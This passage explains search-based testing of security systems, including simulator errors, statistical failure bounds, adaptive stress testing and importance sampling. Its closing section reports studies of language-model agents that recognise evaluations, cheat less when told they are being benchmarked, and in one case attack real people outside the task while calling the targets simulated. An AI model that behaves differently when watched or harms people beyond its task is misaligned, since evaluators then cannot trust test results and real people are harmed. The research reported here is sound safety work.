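Simulator errors are a bigger problem for a guided search than for random testing, because the search favours plans that score well. If a simulator checks for collisions once a second, a boat travelling at 20 metres per second moves 20 metres between checks and can jump over a breakwater ten metres wide. Few random plans would send a boat straight at the breakwater at full speed, but a plan that does gets an excellent score, and the search then produces more like it. The flights at negative altitude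 in the 1994 aircraft tests were an early case of a search using impossible behaviour. The *Bibliography for our works on using learning of behavior* lists a 2020 conference paper by Austin and Denzinger with a warning in its title: "(Energy) Policies Can Be Complicated: So Be Careful With Your Simulators!"

Running an attack in several simulators can expose an error that only one of them contains, but not a simplification they all share. Physical equipment gives a stronger check. For the Calgary group's surveillance study, Thornton and colleagues built a scaled-down physical system in which fixed and mobile camera platforms watched for intruders and defended against them. The cameras in such a system rarely cover every area all the time, so a policy has to decide where the mobile ones go. A weakness can come from the combination of cameras, movement and policy even if every component works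 well, but designers usually improve each component separately, on the assumption that better components make a better whole.

The 2010 report describes a physical demonstration of one of the two weaknesses that the search had found. The later article, *Automated Testing of Physical Security*, also reports that the researchers could repeat successful simulated attacks on their small physical system. These results are good evidence that the attacks did not depend on a fault in the simulator, but weaker evidence about a full-sized site, which has weather, guards and much longer distances. The article argues that the method could test larger installations because it scales, but a demonstration on a model does not establish how many of the attacks would also work at full size.

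Simulators can also miss real failures. If the simulated radar never loses a boat in heavy rain, the search cannot find an attack that depends on rain. Testers usually discover that a failure is false when they try to reproduce it, but this check can't reveal failures that the search never found.

### When random tests find nothing

A clean series of independent random tests puts a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

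(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 1,000 tests and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A system that fails more often than this would pass all 1,000 tests less than 5% of the time, so testers say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower.

The rule requires many tests when failures have to be very rare. A limit of one failure in 100,000 requires 300,000 tests without a failure. At half an hour each, these would take 17 years in a real harbour with one patrol boat. A simulator that needs one second per test would finish in three and a half days.

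The limit applies only to the kind of test the tester drew at random. Random lists of moves mostly produce boats that wander, so 1,000 runs without a failure would be weak evidence of how the system performs on a normal night in the harbour. To estimate the failure rate on normal nights, the tester would have to draw courses, speeds and weather in their real proportions.

Even a correct failure rate for normal nights is a poor guide to how the patrol will do against a deliberate attacker. If only one plan in a million gets past the patrol but a smuggler knows that plan, the patrol can fail every time the smuggler comes. This is the main reason to search for failures when random tests have found none.

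### When a guided search finds nothing

The 3/n rule does not work for tests that an optimiser has chosen. For example, a genetic algorithm might also use 1,000 runs, with 50 random plans in its first generation and 950 variants after that. It converges on the plan in which both intruders rush straight in, and no variant gets closer than 300 metres. Most of the 950 runs repeat nearly the same attack, so they provide almost no information about decoys. Only the first 50 runs are an independent random sample, so the limit is 5.8% instead of 0.3%.

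A guided search that finds no failures can be better evidence that none exist than an equal number of random tests. If the nearness measure reliably leads the search towards failures, a search that ends far from one is a good reason for confidence. To quantify that confidence, the tester needs to know how likely the search would have been to find a failure if one existed.

A tester can estimate how likely the search is to find a fault by planting known faults in copies of the patrol software and counting how many it finds. Suppose the tester initially puts the probability of a serious fault in the real software at 50%. If the search finds 90% of the planted faults, then finding nothing in the real software lowers that probability to 9%. If it finds 30% of them, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 41%. These figures assume that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which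 is optimistic because people tend to plant the faults they can imagine.

Repeating the whole search also helps, as long as each search starts from a new random population. The tester can then treat each complete search as one independent test. If 20 searches find nothing, the chance that another search of the same kind would succeed is below 14%, with 95% confidence. But the system may still have many faults that this kind of search can never find. If the encoding has no action for "follow the ferry", all 20 searches will miss an attack that requires it.

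### Finding the most likely failure

Some failures require such an unlikely series of events that a developer may reasonably fix others first. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. Engineers developed it for software that prevents aircraft collisions, and Koren and Kochenderfer used a form of it in their car and pedestrian tests.

A simulator normally draws chance events, such as gusts of wind and radar dropouts, from a probability model. In adaptive stress testing, the search chooses the events itself and uses the model to work out how likely its choices are. If the events in a run are x₁ to x_T and do not depend on each other, the probability of the whole path is

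P = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T).

Since this number can be extremely small, the search usually adds up logarithms instead:

log P = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T).

A higher value means a more likely path. A run that ends without a failure gets a large penalty, which grows with how far the run was from one. The penalty makes the search look for failures, and the logarithms make it prefer likely ones. If later events depend on earlier ones, the program uses each event's probability given the events before it.

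Suppose the search finds three ways for B to reach the pier. Counting only the unusual events, they compare as follows:

| What happens | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The radar loses B three times, with a 10% chance each time | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| The ferry blocks the patrol boat (0.5%) and the radar loses B once (10%) | 0.0005 | −7.6 |
| The patrol boat's engine stalls (0.01%) | 0.0001 | −9.2 |

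The search ranks the radar failure above the engine failure. A search that rewarded only short attacks might have ranked the engine failure higher, because that failure needs just one event.

The probability of the most likely failure path is only a lower bound on the overall failure rate. In this example, the patrol could fail far more often than the radar path occurs. A hundred other failure paths with a probability of 0.0001 each would have a combined probability of 0.01, ten times that of the radar path, and the search could report the radar path and miss the others.

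The method also needs believable probabilities. Engineers can measure how often a radar loses a boat, but they can hardly measure how often a smuggler will think of a decoy. Adaptive stress testing therefore suits weather, faulty equipment and ordinary traffic better than opponents who choose their actions.

### Turning directed tests into a failure rate

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous conditions and still estimate how often the system fails in normal use. The tester draws runs from a distribution q that produces dangerous conditions more often than the normal distribution p does. Each failure then gets a weight that corrects for this:

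estimated failure rate = [f(x₁)w(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)w(xₙ)] ÷ n,

w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x).

Here f(x) is 1 if run x fails and 0 otherwise. If the tester makes certain conditions 50 times as common as normal, each failure under those conditions counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

Suppose fog covers the harbour on 1% of nights, and the tester simulates 500 foggy nights and 500 clear ones:

| Weather | Share of real nights | Share of test runs | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
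|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Clear | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 |

The patrol failed in 10.1% of test runs, but the estimated failure rate for real nights is (2.00 + 1.98) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.4%.

The estimate is also fragile in this example, because the single failure on a clear night counts for as much as 99 failures in fog. If that run had passed, the estimate would have been 0.2%, and with one more clear-night failure it would have been 0.6%. The extra foggy runs therefore make the estimate no more precise than testing on 1,000 randomly chosen nights. If the patrol never failed on clear nights, the same test would be about eight times as precise as random testing, because it would concentrate its runs on fog, where all the failures would occur.

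The test must also have some chance of including every condition in which the system can fail. A test with 1,000 foggy nights and no clear ones would give an estimate of about 0.2%. This estimate would miss half the real failures, and the tester couldn't tell from the results that they were missing.

Testers cannot apply these weights directly to the record of a genetic algorithm. The probability q that the algorithm produces a particular plan depends on all the earlier scores, selections and mutations, so it is normally unknown. Testers can instead use the search only to find dangerous conditions, then define a new distribution that produces similar conditions often and draw new runs from it. If 10% of these runs come from the normal distribution, no weight can exceed 10, which keeps a few runs from completely dominating the estimate.

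Weighting is harder for long runs because the weights multiply from step to step. If the tester doubles the probability of each of 30 independent events, a run that contains all 30 has a weight of 1/2³⁰, or about one in a billion. Thousands of such failures would hardly affect the estimate, while one failure that contains few of these events could determine it. Changing the probabilities of only the few events that matter most keeps the weights manageable.

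Importance sampling corrects for how the tests were chosen, but not for errors in the simulator or the probability model. If fog really occurs on 3% of nights, the foggy failures in the example should count three times as much.

### Comparing two designs

A developer often needs only to choose between two designs, which doesn't require an exact failure rate. The tester can run the same search against both and compare how often and how quickly it succeeds. Hudson and Denzinger applied exploratory testing to such decisions in two papers listed in the *Bibliography for our works on using learning of behavior*, one on the choice of a security mechanism (2019) and one on combinations of mechanisms (2020).

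For example, the harbour authority could compare its current patrol rule, "chase the nearest boat", with a new one, "chase the boat that will reach the pier first". The tester runs ten searches against each rule, all with the same budget and each with a new random population. Suppose the search breaks the old rule nine times and the new rule three times. If it were equally likely to break either rule, a difference at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

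Some simulator errors matter less in a comparison because they affect both designs. If all the intruders are a little too fast, both patrols will look worse than they are, but the better one may still score higher. The comparison becomes unreliable when one design depends more on the part that is wrong. The new rule has to predict where each boat is going, so a simulator in which boats keep unusually steady courses would favour it.

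The ranking also assumes that the search is equally good at finding the weaknesses of both designs. The search will quickly break the old rule if its list of macro actions includes a ready-made decoy. The new rule may have a weakness that an intruder can exploit only by changing course at the last moment, and the search may have no convenient way to express that move.

A different attacker can reverse the ranking of patrol strategies. Suppose one patrol always stops a lone intruder but falls for decoys, while another ignores decoys but sometimes reacts too late to a lone intruder. The first patrol would rank higher in a search with one attack agent, but the second would rank higher if the search used two. Ward and colleagues tested several patrol strategies against their learning intruder, but a ranking based on those tests would hold only for intruders of that kind.

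The tester should run a new search for attacks on each design. Replaying old decoy attacks against the new patrol rule would make it look safe only because nobody had yet designed attacks for it. In Zhang and Yang's privacy tests, the first defence seemed almost completely effective until a new search found attacks designed for it.

Running new searches for every combination of mechanisms a developer wants to compare takes a long time. Ten mechanisms that can each be on or off give 1,023 combinations with at least one switched on. Running ten 15-minute searches for each combination would take 107 days on one computer. Even the best combination may not be good enough, because a ranking has no minimum standard unless the developer sets one.

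### Agents that recognise a test

Comparisons between language-model agents are also complicated because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In a small and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%, so the gap between the two models doubled from 23 to 46 percentage points.

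Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

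A model's belief that it is in a simulation does not make a failure harmless. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people outside the task. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.
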